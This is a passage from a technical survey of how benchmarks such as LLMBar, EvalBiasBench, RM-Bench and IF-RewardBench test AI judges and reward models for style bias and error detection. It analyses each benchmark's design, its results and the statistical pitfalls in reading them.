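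The 2023 finding about reasoning has not held up well for models trained to reason. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off on RewardBench's Chat Hard category, which includes LLMBar's adversarial subsets along with other pairs. Reasoning raised the 4B-parameter model from 60.1% to 78.8% and the 1.7B model from 46.6% to 60.1%. The 0.6B model gained only two points and stayed below 50%. GPT-4's short explanations in 2023 may have only justified a first impression, whereas longer reasoning gives a capable model a chance to notice that a response answers the wrong question.

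LLMBar is still in use. *Can We Trust This Evaluation? (2026)* runs five open-weight judges on it, each limited to a one-letter verdict. But the results above come from small models or from 2024, so they are weak evidence about the largest judges of 2026. The gains on JudgeBench suggest that those judges would do considerably better than GPT-4 did.

### Sorting distractors by type of bias

A low score on LLMBar does not show which feature of a distractor misled the judge. The cube explanation, for example, is longer, more fluent and more general than "96". Park and colleagues tried to separate such causes in EvalBiasBench, a set of 80 pairs. They ran six judges on existing benchmarks, including LLMBar, read the errors and guessed a cause for each kind of error. They then tested each guess on more examples and kept it only if most judges consistently did worse. Suspected preferences for bullet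 points, a friendly tone and repeating words from the instruction all failed this test, which left six types of bias.

| Type | What attracts the judge | Pairs | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | A longer response | 17 | 91.2% | 61.8% |
| Concreteness | Citations, numbers and technical terms | 14 | 92.9% | 89.3% |
| Empty reference | An answer about a text the user forgot to include | 13 | 50.0% | 65.4% |
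| Content continuation | A continuation of the user's text instead of the task | 12 | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Nested instruction | An answer to a question inside the user's text | 12 | 91.7% | 66.7% |
| Familiar knowledge | A well-known fact or idiom that doesn't fit the request | 12 | 95.8% | 75.0% |

GPT-4o was the better judge overall, scoring 86.9% against 75.0%, but it did no better than chance on pairs where the user had left out the text to be summarised and one response invented its contents. The right response in such a pair asks for the missing text or admits the uncertainty.

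One length item asks for a quick adventure story that includes the words "sailors" and "boat". The longer response is a lively tale of Captain Jack, a treasure map and a dragon, but it contains neither word. GPT-4o and Prometheus 2, an open model built for judging, both chose the longer response. Prometheus 2's output also included the false claim that both stories contained the required words.

Length could easily have confounded the other five types. Park and colleagues tested one of their own judges on LLMBar and found that length began to matter once the wrong response was more than twice as long as the right one. They therefore edited the pairs in those five types so that neither response was twice as long as the other. This limits the effect of length, at least for judges with a similar threshold, but does not remove it.

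Each type has few pairs, so in a group of 12 a single pair changes the score by about eight percentage points. Selection is also a problem, because the examples that confirmed a bias went into the benchmark, which therefore favours weaknesses of the six judges the researchers started with. The researchers recommend the benchmark only as a supporting test, and note that some distractors are artificial and may not resemble what models ordinarily write.

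### When plain writing becomes the cue

The main strength of these designs is that they can produce below-chance scores. A judge that can't tell which response is right will guess and score about 50%, so one that scores 30% must be responding to something that favors the wrong response.

High scores are harder to interpret, as in the earlier example where the wrong response is always longer. The plainer response is usually right in LLMBar's pairs, so a judge that dislikes polish could do very well without checking the substance of either response.

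This matters most if developers train judges on similar pairs. Park and colleagues built OffsetBias, a training set of 8,504 pairs in which GPT-4 wrote most of the wrong responses. About 3,000 of the pairs follow the GPTInst recipe, in which a stronger model answers a slightly different instruction. Adding the set to ordinary preference data raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 63.7% to 76.3% on LLMBar's adversarial set. When the researchers left out the GPTInst-style pairs, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 67.2% on the whole of LLMBar, but by less than half a point on two other benchmarks. The judge may have learned to check responses against the instruction, a skill those benchmarks rarely need. It may also have learned to distrust answers that sound like GPT-4. The results fit both explanations, and the researchers acknowledge that their data introduces a bias "in the opposite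 direction".

The reward model they trained gives some reason for concern. Its score on Chat Hard rose from 65.1% to 80.7%, but its score on RewardBench's ordinary Chat category fell from 99.4% to 97.2%, and it got 7 of the 12 familiar-knowledge pairs right, down from 11. These losses are small in absolute terms, but a judge that had only become more careful should not have done worse on the easy pairs.

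Prompts can exploit the same cue. Part of GPT-4's gain on the adversarial set could come from a preference for brevity, because the rules that raised its score instruct it to penalise extra content, and distractors often have more of it. The gain was 14.5 points on Neighbor, 9.8 on GPTInst and only 1.1 on GPTOut. GPT-4 also improved slightly on the natural set, from 93.5% to 95.5%, so the rules did not make it reject good responses in general.

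Each of the Neighbor and GPTInst pairs, which make up 226 of the 319, comes with two instructions, so a builder can cancel out a fixed style preference by showing the same two responses under both. Under "How do you calculate the surface area of a cube?", the explanation is right and "96" is wrong. A judge that always prefers the polished response, or always the plain one, will then be right once and wrong once, for a score of 50%. Only a judge that reads the instruction can do better. The builder would have to confirm that each response fails the other instruction, and should report the two halves separately, since the reversed version will be easy for any judge that prefers polished responses.

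Even a balanced version would test relevance more than correctness. The distractors in these 226 pairs answer a different instruction, often accurately, so a judge can reject them without checking any facts or calculations.

A smaller experiment by Zeng and colleagues suggests another way to balance the cue. They paired plain responses from LLaMA-7B with more polished ones from the datasets, and used a program to find a wording constraint that only the plain response happened to meet. They added this constraint to the instruction as its first priority. GPT-4 scored 46.6% on these pairs with the rules in its prompt, and only 55.6% with its best prompt. The same search could find constraints that only the polished response meets. In a set with equal numbers of both kinds, a judge would gain no advantage from preferring plain or polished responses, and a program could verify every label.

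## Planting a defect in a good response

A distractor usually differs from the right response in many ways, so a wrong verdict doesn't show what misled the judge. A test builder can narrow the difference by copying a good response and introducing one known error into the copy, which becomes the worse response in the pair. The two responses are otherwise identical, so they share nearly all of their style.

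Researchers studying language understanding used this technique before there were AI judges. They built *contrast sets* by changing a few words in a test item so that the correct answer changed. For example, in a test of sorting film reviews into positive and negative, "The plot drags, but I loved it" might become "The plot drags, and I hated it". A program that has only learned to treat "drags" as a bad sign will call both reviews negative and get the first one wrong.

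In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to judges. They argue that the original response need not be perfect, because the test measures only whether the edited version scores lower, and they hand-checked only a quarter of the originals. The argument works if the edit makes the response worse in one respect and better in none, because a fault that both versions share then can't affect which is better.

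### One wrong word

In RM-Bench's example about Schrödinger's cat, replacing "superposition" (being in two states at once) with "entanglement" (a link between particles) lowered the reward only from 4.48 to 4.47. Developers usually train reward models so that a difference in reward corresponds to a probability:

probability that y_c is preferred = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(x, y_c) − R(x, y_r))).

A difference of 0.01 gives the correct response a 50.25% chance of being preferred, so the reward model barely penalized the error. Against the longer wrong version, which scored 4.66, that chance falls to 45.5%. The added clause raised the reward by 0.19, while the correct word raised it by 0.01. Comparing the two short responses could not have revealed the preference for the longer response, because they are equally long.

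To build the chat set, Liu and colleagues took prompts from AlpacaEval and removed 286 that don't call for factual knowledge, such as "How are you feeling today?", which left 519. They had GPT-4o answer each prompt and then insert factual errors into its answers. People checked that the original was correct and that the edited version contained an error, and dropped the prompt if either check failed. The paper reports 183 surviving pairs in its text but 129 in its table of statistics, so about 65% or 75% of the 519 prompts were lost, depending on which count is right.

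The examples in the paper come with a note on why the worse response is wrong. A builder could also compare a judge's explanation with such a note to see whether the judge found the error or chose the right response for some other reason.

The longer versions of these responses are less well controlled. In the cat item, the detailed correct version mentions the year 1935 and says that the experiment is not real, while the detailed wrong version does neither. A judge that rewards detail could choose correctly without detecting the word "entanglement". Across the chat set, however, the wrong responses are longer in detailed plain text, averaging 406 tokens against 351 for the correct ones. The concise correct and wrong versions both average 40 tokens. The concise pairs therefore come closest to differing only in substance.

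### Twenty-two kinds of defect

Doddapaneni and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write long answers to 500 prompts and then edit them to add defects, with separate instructions for each of 22 kinds. They based the kinds on mistakes language models were known to make. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes added the wrong kind of defect, or described an error it had not put into the text, so 17 graduate students reviewed the edits. An edit counted as a defect only if the reviewer thought the edited answer deserved a lower score. This left 1,884 defective answers.

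GPT-4-Turbo was also a judge. It compared each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The table shows some of its results with a prompt that named the quality to assess and gave detailed rules. A miss is any outcome other than choosing the original both times.

| Planted defect | Example or description | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Sentences no longer fit together | 8% |
| Opposite fact | "Will have" becomes "won't have" | 27% |
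| Calculation | 2 + 3 = 6 | 27% |
| Named entity | "Poland" becomes "London" | 28% |
| Final answer | Correct working, wrong result | 34% |
| Grammar | "This are good" | 64% |
| Removed fact | An essential fact is missing | 87% |
| Spelling | "Tocixity" | 93% |
| Chronology | Events or steps out of order | 97% |
| Assumption | A wrong assumption about the request | 98% |

The judge missed deleted facts far more often than negated ones. The gap was smaller with some of the other prompts, but the judge missed deletions more often with all five prompts tested. A deletion doesn't introduce a false statement, so the judge has to notice that a fact in one response is missing from the other.

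Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude that judges failed to detect more than half of the defects on average. They count ties as misses, so this failure rate does not necessarily mean that the judges did worse than guessing. With a prompt that asked only for a verdict, GPT-4-Turbo chose the original in both orders for 40% of the 1,884 pairs and the edited answer for under 2%. It called 36% ties and gave contradictory verdicts on nearly all the rest. If it had been forced to choose and had guessed on the undecided pairs, it would have scored roughly 70%.

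Several judges scored well below 50% on LLMBar, but here GPT-4-Turbo preferred the edited answer in only 5 of 1,803 cases, excluding the pairs with a wrong assumption. A planted defect mostly tests whether a judge detects an error, and rarely leads it to prefer the wrong response.

A tie could also mean that the judge detected the defect but treated it as unimportant, as many readers would treat one misspelling in a long answer. The researchers looked for such cases in a related test, where GPT-4-Turbo scored each answer separately and explained its score. When the edited answer scored no lower than the original, they used GPT-3.5-Turbo to check whether the explanation mentioned any mistake. It found a mention in about 15% of cases, some of which may have been about a mistake other than the planted one. Most of the defects that didn't lower the score therefore seem to have gone unmentioned,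 although a short explanation need not list every typo.

The pairs with a wrong assumption are harder to interpret. With the detailed prompt, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the edited answer in 65 of 81 pairs and the original in only two. It may have rewarded the extra commitment or detail the assumption added. Some of the edits may also have improved the answer. The reviewers had ruled that each edit deserved a penalty, but they could see GPT-4-Turbo's explanation of the supposed error, which could have made the error seem more serious than it was.

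### Edits that should change nothing

A judge could do well on planted defects by penalising every edit it detects. To check for this, Doddapaneni and colleagues included 516 edits that should not affect the score. Some were attempted defects that the reviewers considered harmless, and others were paraphrases by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

GPT-4-Turbo called 93% of these pairs ties with the verdict-only prompt and 72% with the detailed prompt. The detailed prompt also raised the share of defects it caught from 40% to about 50%, but part of that gain may have come from the model declaring one answer better more often.

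The harmless edits also showed that much of the apparent skill of Meta's Llama 3 70B at catching defects came from rarely giving any answer full marks. In one version of the test, each judge scored the edited answer with the original as a reference. Llama 3 gave full marks to at most 5% of the defective answers in any of the four broad categories, compared with up to 49% for GPT-4-Turbo. But it also gave full marks to only 13% of the harmless edits, compared with 63% for GPT-4-Turbo.

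### Planted errors and ordinary errors

A judge's overall score depends on how often the builder plants each kind of defect. In the table, GPT-4-Turbo caught 73% of negated facts and 7% of misspellings. A test with equal numbers of both would give it 40%, and a test with nine negated facts for every misspelling would give it 66%. The second mixture is probably closer to what a judge will be given, because language models now rarely misspell words. A builder should report results for each kind of defect, or weight them by how often models make each mistake.

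Planted errors may also be easier to find than ordinary ones. The first RewardBench has 984 code pairs, each with a correct program and a copy with a bug added by a person. Its 447 mathematics pairs each have a correct solution by a person and a faulty one by a language model. By 2024, top reward models had reached 97% on these reasoning pairs. RM-Bench draws its code problems from the same collection, but takes both the right and wrong programs from GPT-4o's attempts. None of the 20 leading reward models in the paper scored above 60% on these problems.

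This comparison is suggestive at best. RM-Bench's code score includes pairs whose responses differ in style, which makes some of them harder. In the RewardBench mathematics pairs, a reward model could tell a person's writing from a model's without checking the solution. Still, a gap of nearly 40 points is a good reason not to treat success on planted bugs as evidence that a judge can find the bugs models write themselves.

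An edit can also make a solution contradict itself. If the builder changes only the last line, the working still leads to the right answer, and a judge can spot the mismatch without solving the problem. An ordinary error usually doesn't leave this clue because it carries through to the final answer. GPT-4-Turbo doesn't seem to have benefited much from the clue, since it missed changed final answers slightly more often than planted calculation errors, but a more careful judge might.

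Near-identical responses are easier to compare than ordinary ones, which differ almost everywhere, because a judge can go straight to the words that differ. Scoring each response separately removes this advantage, so a judge that does much better when it sees the pair side by side may be comparing wording more than checking facts.

A one-word edit preserves the style but may make little difference to the value of a long answer. A larger edit makes more difference, but it is more likely to change the length or tone and may even improve the response in some respect. For instance, deleting a fact shortens the answer, which a reader who wanted a brief one might prefer.

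### Answering and refusing

Some qualities, such as safety, have no correct answer for a builder to alter. In RM-Bench's safety pairs, the defect is instead a wrong decision about whether to help. For 157 harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, the better response answers and the worse one refuses. For 284 harmful prompts, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, the better response refuses and the worse one complies.

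These responses differ throughout, so the pairs don't isolate a small edit. A judge can also recognise a refusal without expertise, but it has to decide whether the prompt is dangerous. The two groups of prompts test for opposite mistakes. A judge that always favours refusal would score 100% on the harmful prompts, 0% on the harmless ones and 64% overall, because most of the prompts are harmful. Reports should therefore give the two scores separately.

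Style is better controlled for the harmless prompts because GPT-4o wrote both responses, with a cautious system prompt (standing instructions to the model) producing the refusals. For the harmful prompts, GPT-4o wrote the refusals, but an open model stripped of its safety training wrote the harmful answers. Because the responses come from different models, a judge could favour GPT-4o's writing without assessing the danger.

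### Instructions with several requirements

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) also uses responses that are worse in a known respect, but with mistakes that models made on their own rather than planted ones. Sixteen models wrote the responses, and all eight responses to a given instruction came from the same model. People or scripts then checked each response against a list of the instruction's requirements, about five on average.

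A pair enters the benchmark only if the better response meets every requirement that the worse one meets, and at least one more. If j_k is 1 when a response meets requirement k and 0 when it doesn't, then

j_k(better) ≥ j_k(worse) for every k, with > for at least one k.

Suppose a user wants an announcement that is under 100 words, gives the date and has a formal tone. Response A gets the length and date right, B only the length, and C only the tone. A beats B because it also gets the date right. A meets more requirements than C too, but the rule excludes that pair because a user who cared most about tone might prefer C.

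Reviewers then removed ambiguous pairs, including those in which the responses differed greatly in style or the worse one was better written. They kept 9,145 pairs (71.2%), and the better response is longer in 49.35% of them. This filtering makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes many pairs in which style and substance conflict, so a judge that relies partly on style could do better on this set than on ordinary responses. Natural errors also cost more to label than planted ones. Wen and colleagues spent about $15,000, or roughly $1.60 per final pair.

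The benchmark scores judges by how closely their ranking of the responses to each instruction matches the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. With the list of requirements, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest among the models at 0.609, and people scored 0.755. Without the list, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 0.572 to 0.513 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0.395 to 0.288. Judges were much better at confirming that a response met a requirement than at identifying violations. They had particular trouble with requirements about style or social situation, where presentation is part of what the user asked for.

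Wen and colleagues also ran their judges on LLMBar's adversarial set, where newer models do much better than those of 2023. Gemini 3 Flash scored 88.7%, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with only 8 billion parameters, scored 88.1%. On IF-RewardBench without the list of requirements, the same two models scored 0.513 and 0.133. Most LLMBar distractors answer a different instruction, whereas both responses in an IF-RewardBench pair attempt the same task and one gets a detail wrong. A judge that reliably rejects answers to the wrong question can evidently still fail to notice a missed requirement.

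Most judges scored below zero on one group of instructions, in which the system prompt, usually written by a developer, conflicts with the user's request. The correct response follows the system prompt, but the judges tended to favour the one that obeyed the user. Of 16 judges, only Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini scored above zero, and GLM-4.6 scored −0.568. Style is probably not the cause here, so a below-chance score can come from a mistaken view of what counts as substance as well as from a preference for style.

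### Flawed research ideas

Research proposals are harder still, because nobody can be sure which of two untested ideas is better. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead compares versions of the same idea. DeepSeek-V3 wrote 15 versions of each of 600 ideas from machine-learning conference papers. Some change only the presentation, for example by adding grand claims or sounding more confident. Others change the substance: a "hollow" version loses its supporting content, a "flawed" one contains weak logic, and an "enriched" one gains useful detail. Mixed versions change both, for example by presenting a flawed idea in confident language.

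Ji and colleagues use three measures:

- The Style Bias Index is the average change in score when only the style changes, so lower is better.
- The Substance Recognition Rate is the share of comparisons in which the version with better substance scores higher.
- The Adversarial Win Rate is the share in which a sound, plainly written idea outscores a weak one with persuasive packaging.

The published formula for the first measure compares both a restyled version and a paraphrase with a plain version. For a judge's score J, however, the plain version cancels out:

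|(J_style − J_plain) − (J_paraphrase − J_plain)| = |J_style − J_paraphrase|.

The index is the average absolute difference between the scores of the restyled version and the paraphrase. It ignores the direction of the change, so random variation in a judge's scores also counts as style bias.

The measures rank judges differently. These are the results for four general-purpose models that saw only the idea, without related literature:

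| Judge | Style Bias Index | Substance Recognition Rate | Adversarial Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.780 | 86% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.487 | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.308 | 51% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.354 | 2% | 1% |

Qwen3.5-27B had the steadiest scores when the style changed, but the smaller Qwen3.5-4B was far better at recognising substance. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review scientific papers, was an extreme case. When given literature from the idea's field as background, it had a Style Bias Index of only 0.078 but scored 0% on both of the other measures. Ji and colleagues think it gave nearly every idea the same score. A judge that does this will show almost no style bias, so a test of style bias also needs pairs in which the substance differs.

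The paper's title claims more than these results support. If persuasive packaging usually overcame substance, judges should do worse when a weak idea is packaged persuasively. Averaged over the four models and three levels of background literature, substance recognition was 50.4% and the Adversarial Win Rate was higher, at 55.4%. The two rates use different comparisons, so this doesn't show that packaging is harmless. Ties count as failures in both, so a judge that guesses would not necessarily score 50%.

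The substance labels are also less certain than the style labels. People checked a sample of the style-only versions and found that more than nine in ten preserved the scientific content. That check did not cover the planted flaws, so the substance labels depend largely on DeepSeek-V3 having made the ideas worse as instructed.

Traces of the editing could also affect the results here. Ji and colleagues trained an extra module to identify an idea's style and warn the judge about it. Across the four models, the module raised substance recognition from 50.4% to 75.9% but lowered the Style Bias Index only from 0.566 to 0.501. The warnings may have helped judges focus on content. But if DeepSeek-V3 writes hollow or flawed ideas in a recognisable way, the module may also have learned to detect those versions. Testing with flaws written by people, or by a model not used to create the training data,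 would help separate these explanations.

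## Crossing correct and incorrect content with several styles

A pair that differs by one planted error tests whether a judge detects the error, and a polished distractor tests whether good writing can mislead it. RM-Bench tests for both with the same prompts. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, each written in three styles, so the more elaborate style can belong to the correct response, the incorrect one or neither.

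### Six responses and nine comparisons

Liu and colleagues started with GPT-4o's usual kind of answer, which is long and full of headings, bullet points and bold type (the detailed Markdown version). They then had GPT-4o make two *style variants*, rewrites meant to change a response's presentation but keep its content. They told it to remove the Markdown without altering the content, which gave a detailed plain-text version, and then to summarise that text, which gave a concise version.

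As described earlier, the chat pairs contain planted errors and the safety pairs contain wrong decisions about refusing. For mathematics and code, GPT-4o answered each problem several times, and the researchers paired a correct attempt with an incorrect one. Programs compared the mathematics answers with an answer key and ran unit tests on the code. As in JudgeBench, the researchers excluded problems that GPT-4o always or never solved.

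Each correct version can face each wrong version, which makes nine comparisons per prompt:

| Correct response | Against concise wrong | Against detailed plain wrong | Against detailed Markdown wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | normal | hard | hard |
| Detailed plain text | easy | normal | hard |
| Detailed Markdown | easy | easy | normal |

*Easy accuracy* is the average of the three cells in which the correct response has the more elaborate style. *Normal accuracy* is the average of the three cells in which the styles match, and *hard accuracy* is the average of the three in which the wrong response has the more elaborate style. The overall figures weight chat, safety, mathematics and code equally.

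A reward model needs to score only six responses per prompt, and those scores determine all nine results. A judge that compares responses side by side has to make nine comparisons, or eighteen to cover both orders. In both cases the results aren't independent, because each response appears in three cells, so nine comparisons from one prompt provide much less information than nine from separate prompts would.

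The number of prompts is uncertain. The paper gives both 183 and 129 as the number of chat items, and it reports that 529 mathematics pairs came from 447 prompts, which is impossible if each prompt yielded one pair. *AdaJudge* (2026) puts the whole benchmark at about 1,330 prompts, which fits 129 chat items, but the chat scores in the original paper fit 183. With 183 prompts and three comparisons each, every score must be a multiple of 1/549, and one published score, 33.88%, is 186/549 rounded. With 129 prompts, every score would be a multiple of 1/387, and none of those rounds to 33.88%. The 2024 chat scores therefore probably come from a larger set than the one later researchers used, so small differences between old and new chat scores mean little.

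### Reading the matrix

The table compares two hypothetical judges. The first always picks the longer response, and the second ignores style and identifies the correct response 75% of the time. In this example, a response in a more elaborate style is always longer, and when two responses share a style, each is equally likely to be longer.

| Correct response | Against concise wrong | Against detailed plain wrong | Against detailed Markdown wrong |
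|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 50% / 75% | 0% / 75% | 0% / 75% |
| Detailed plain text | 100% / 75% | 50% / 75% | 0% / 75% |
| Detailed Markdown | 100% / 75% | 100% / 75% | 50% / 75% |

The length-only judge scores 100% on easy pairs, 50% on normal pairs and 0% on hard pairs, for an average of 50%. The judge that ignores style scores 75% on all three. A preference for longer responses doesn't raise the average over the full matrix, as it would on a test in which the correct response is usually longer.

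Most reward models fall somewhere between these two, because they combine content and style in a single score. Let d be the margin by which a reward model scores the correct content above the wrong content, and let b be the bonus it gives to the more elaborate style. It is right

- on a normal pair when d > 0,
- on an easy pair when d + b > 0,
- on a hard pair when d − b > 0.

If b is positive, style changes the result only where the content margin is smaller than the bonus. Easy accuracy minus hard accuracy is the share of such pairs. If the model prefers plainer responses, b is negative and so is the gap. Normal accuracy doesn't depend on b at all. (This is a simplification, since a real model may reward length and Markdown differently, and may do so more on some prompts than on others.)

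A model's normal accuracy thus measures how well it detects errors, and the gap between its easy and hard accuracy shows in which direction and how often style sways its judgments. Hard accuracy alone can't separate error detection from the effect of style because it depends on both.

### The 2024 results

Liu and colleagues tested 36 reward models. These four show how far apart the patterns were:

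| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2.5 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 87.0% | 54.2% | 15.5% | 71.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 42.4 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 24.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | −11.9 |

The Tulu model's results were close to those of the length-only judge. It was right on 87% of easy pairs but barely better than chance when the styles matched.

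Skywork-Reward had the highest average accuracy, 70.1%. It chose the correct response in three-quarters of the pairs with matched styles, but in only 46.6% of the hard pairs, where the wrong response was more elaborate, which is worse than chance. Its accuracy on hard pairs was 33.9% in chat, 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, an average of 31%. To reach 46.6% overall, it must have scored about 93% in safety, presumably because a refusal is easy to recognise in any style.

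SOLAR-10.7B shows why hard accuracy is not enough. It is a chat model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A model trained this way can still act as a reward model, scoring a response by how much more likely the training has made it.

Of the 20 models with the best averages, SOLAR had by far the highest hard accuracy and by far the lowest easy accuracy. It was biased toward plainer responses, which can look like resistance to style when only hard accuracy is reported. In mathematics, it scored 44.5% on easy pairs, 52.3% on normal pairs and 60.0% on hard pairs. It could hardly tell right solutions from wrong ones when their styles matched, so its score on hard pairs came mostly from this bias. It did well in chat, with a normal accuracy of 82.7%. The same pattern appears in the full table, where the three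 models with the highest hard accuracy all did worse on easy pairs than on hard ones.

Liu and colleagues also compared a reward model and a DPO model trained on the same 60,000 pairs from each of four collections. All eight models have 13 billion parameters. The table gives their easy, normal and hard accuracies.

| Training data | Reward model | DPO model |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 69.2 / 61.4 / 49.7 | 53.6 / 63.0 / 69.6 |
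| StackExchange | 86.7 / 60.3 / 23.7 | 79.5 / 63.0 / 37.2 |
| Nectar | 61.5 / 55.5 / 45.4 | 86.7 / 64.3 / 25.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 87.0 / 54.2 / 15.5 | 82.8 / 60.2 / 29.5 |

The reward models are within about seven points of each other on normal pairs, but their easy–hard gaps range from 16 to 72 points. Training data evidently affected style preference much more than the ability to detect errors. However, data alone doesn't determine which style a model prefers. After training on HH-RLHF, a set of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, the reward model favoured elaborate responses and the DPO model favoured plain ones.

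### Later results

The paper's conclusion that even the best reward models struggle to beat chance on hard pairs is out of date. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained judges that reason before giving a verdict. The judge first solves the problem itself if the prompt involves mathematics or code, and otherwise first writes the criteria it will use. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) kept the usual kind of reward model, which gives a score without explanation, but trained it on far more data, using 26 million preference pairs chosen from a pool of 40 million.

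| Judge or reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.8% | 63.4% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o | 83.4% | 75.6% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.1% | 77.6% | 64.7% |
| RM-R1, 7B (from a DeepSeek-distilled model) | 75.9% | 73.1% | 68.1% |
| RM-R1, 32B (from a DeepSeek-distilled model) | 89.5% | 85.4% | 76.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
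| Skywork-Reward-V2, best model | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The smaller RM-R1 model and the 2024 Skywork model detect errors about equally well, with normal accuracies of 73.1% and 74.7%. The easy–hard gap is 8 points for RM-R1 and 42 for Skywork, but an overall average would put RM-R1 only two points ahead.

Models can also have a small gap between easy and hard accuracy without reasoning. The best Skywork-Reward-V2 model has a gap of four points. The gap also narrows with size, as easy accuracy rose by less than 2 points from the 0.6-billion-parameter version to the 8-billion one, while hard accuracy rose by 15. The best model has little room left to improve on RM-Bench, with 97.6% easy, 96.9% normal and 93.5% hard accuracy. The prompts and the recipe for making the pairs have been public since 2024, so very high scores may partly reflect training on similar material.

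### Hard accuracy as a target

Developers now use RM-Bench to check methods for removing style bias, and the easy, normal and hard accuracies together show what such a method has done. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimated how each training pair affected a 9-billion-parameter reward model's performance on those three splits, then reweighted the pairs and retrained the model.

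| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| New weights | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |

Easy accuracy fell by 14.0 points, hard accuracy rose by 14.2 and normal accuracy hardly changed. The simple model predicts this pattern when b shrinks and d stays the same. The reward model lost much of its bias toward elaborate responses but became no better at detecting errors. Reducing that bias may still be useful, because a chat model trained against a reward model will exploit it. But Wang and colleagues calculated the weights from RM-Bench, so the gain there is no evidence that the method works elsewhere. On RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

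*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that existing debiasing methods consistently raised accuracy on hard pairs but lowered it on easy ones. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) examined reward models that score several qualities separately and subtract points for verbosity. This penalty can overcorrect, turning a correct verdict on an easy pair into a wrong one.

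Reporting only the hard split therefore leaves out useful information. The main results of *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) give only hard accuracy, which rose from a mean of 52.5% to 60.8% across five reward models after edits to the final layer. Without the easy and normal figures, a reader can't tell whether the models became indifferent to style or began to prefer brevity. The method does, however, limit how much each edit may reduce accuracy on ordinary preference data.

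The figures are also hard to compare with those in the original RM-Bench paper. The unedited InternLM2-7B has a hard accuracy of 58.3% in *BiasReducer* but 45.1% in the RM-Bench paper. One likely reason is that *BiasReducer* averages over all pairs, which gives mathematics and safety more weight than chat and code, while RM-Bench weights the four domains equally.

### How much content the rewriting removes

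The matrix separates style from substance only if rewriting a response in another style doesn't change its substance. The correct responses' average token counts suggest that rewriting often does change it.

| Domain | Detailed Markdown | Detailed plain text | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 423 | 351 | 40 |
| Safety | 385 | 172 | 25 |
| Mathematics | 720 | 500 | 319 |
| Code | 664 | 628 | 503 |

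Shortening a chat answer from 351 tokens to 40 removes some of its content. The concise version may keep the key fact, but it loses the examples, qualifications and background a reader might want. Code loses much less, because the program has to stay and only the explanation can shrink.

The step that was supposed to remove only Markdown also removes content. The safety answers lose more than half their tokens there, probably more than asterisks and heading marks can account for. In the item about Schrödinger's cat, the Markdown version of the incorrect answer includes the year 1935, but the plain version made from it doesn't. The Markdown version of the correct answer describes the Geiger counter, the hammer and the poison, but the plain version mentions none of them.

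Rewriting can also remove part of the error. One code problem requires a function that rounds to the nearest integer and rounds halves away from zero, so 14.5 becomes 15. The wrong program uses Python's built-in rounding, which turns 14.5 into 14. Both detailed versions of the wrong response include the false claim that Python rounds halves away from zero. The concise version omits this claim, so a judge has to notice the fault in the code alone.

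When a judge prefers the long wrong answer to the short right one in a hard pair, it may be rewarding the extra true information, which many readers would also value. In easy pairs, the correct response has both the extra information and the correct fact. The gap between a judge's results on easy and hard pairs therefore reflects a preference for information as well as for style.

Comparing domains gives a rough check on how much the lost information matters. The concise version keeps 64% of the plain version's length in mathematics but only 11% in chat, so if lost information caused most of the gap, the gap should be much smaller in mathematics. For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the gap is 59 points in mathematics and 61 in chat. This suggests that style causes much of the gap, although a mathematics summary may leave out steps a judge could reasonably want.

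Responses matched in style can still differ in length. In chat, the wrong responses are about 16% longer than the correct ones, both in Markdown and in detailed plain text. These supposedly neutral pairs therefore give judges biased toward shorter responses a slight advantage over those biased toward longer ones. This may partly explain SOLAR's score of 82.7% on normal chat pairs, the highest in the paper.

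The correctness labels may also be wrong for some rewrites. Answer keys and unit tests established which sampled attempts were right, but the paper describes no second round of tests on GPT-4o's rewrites. A model asked to summarise a faulty solution could correct the error, or introduce one into a good solution. Rerunning the same checks on the rewritten mathematics and code would catch most of these cases with little extra work, but a person needs to read the chat rewrites.

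The three styles do not vary length and formatting independently. RM-Bench has no concise Markdown version, and its Markdown responses are also the longest, so a preference for them could be due to either length or formatting. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark leaves out other styles. For example, they found that one Tulu reward model strongly preferred code without explanation, which differences in length and Markdown don't fully capture.

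### Controlling the kind of error as well

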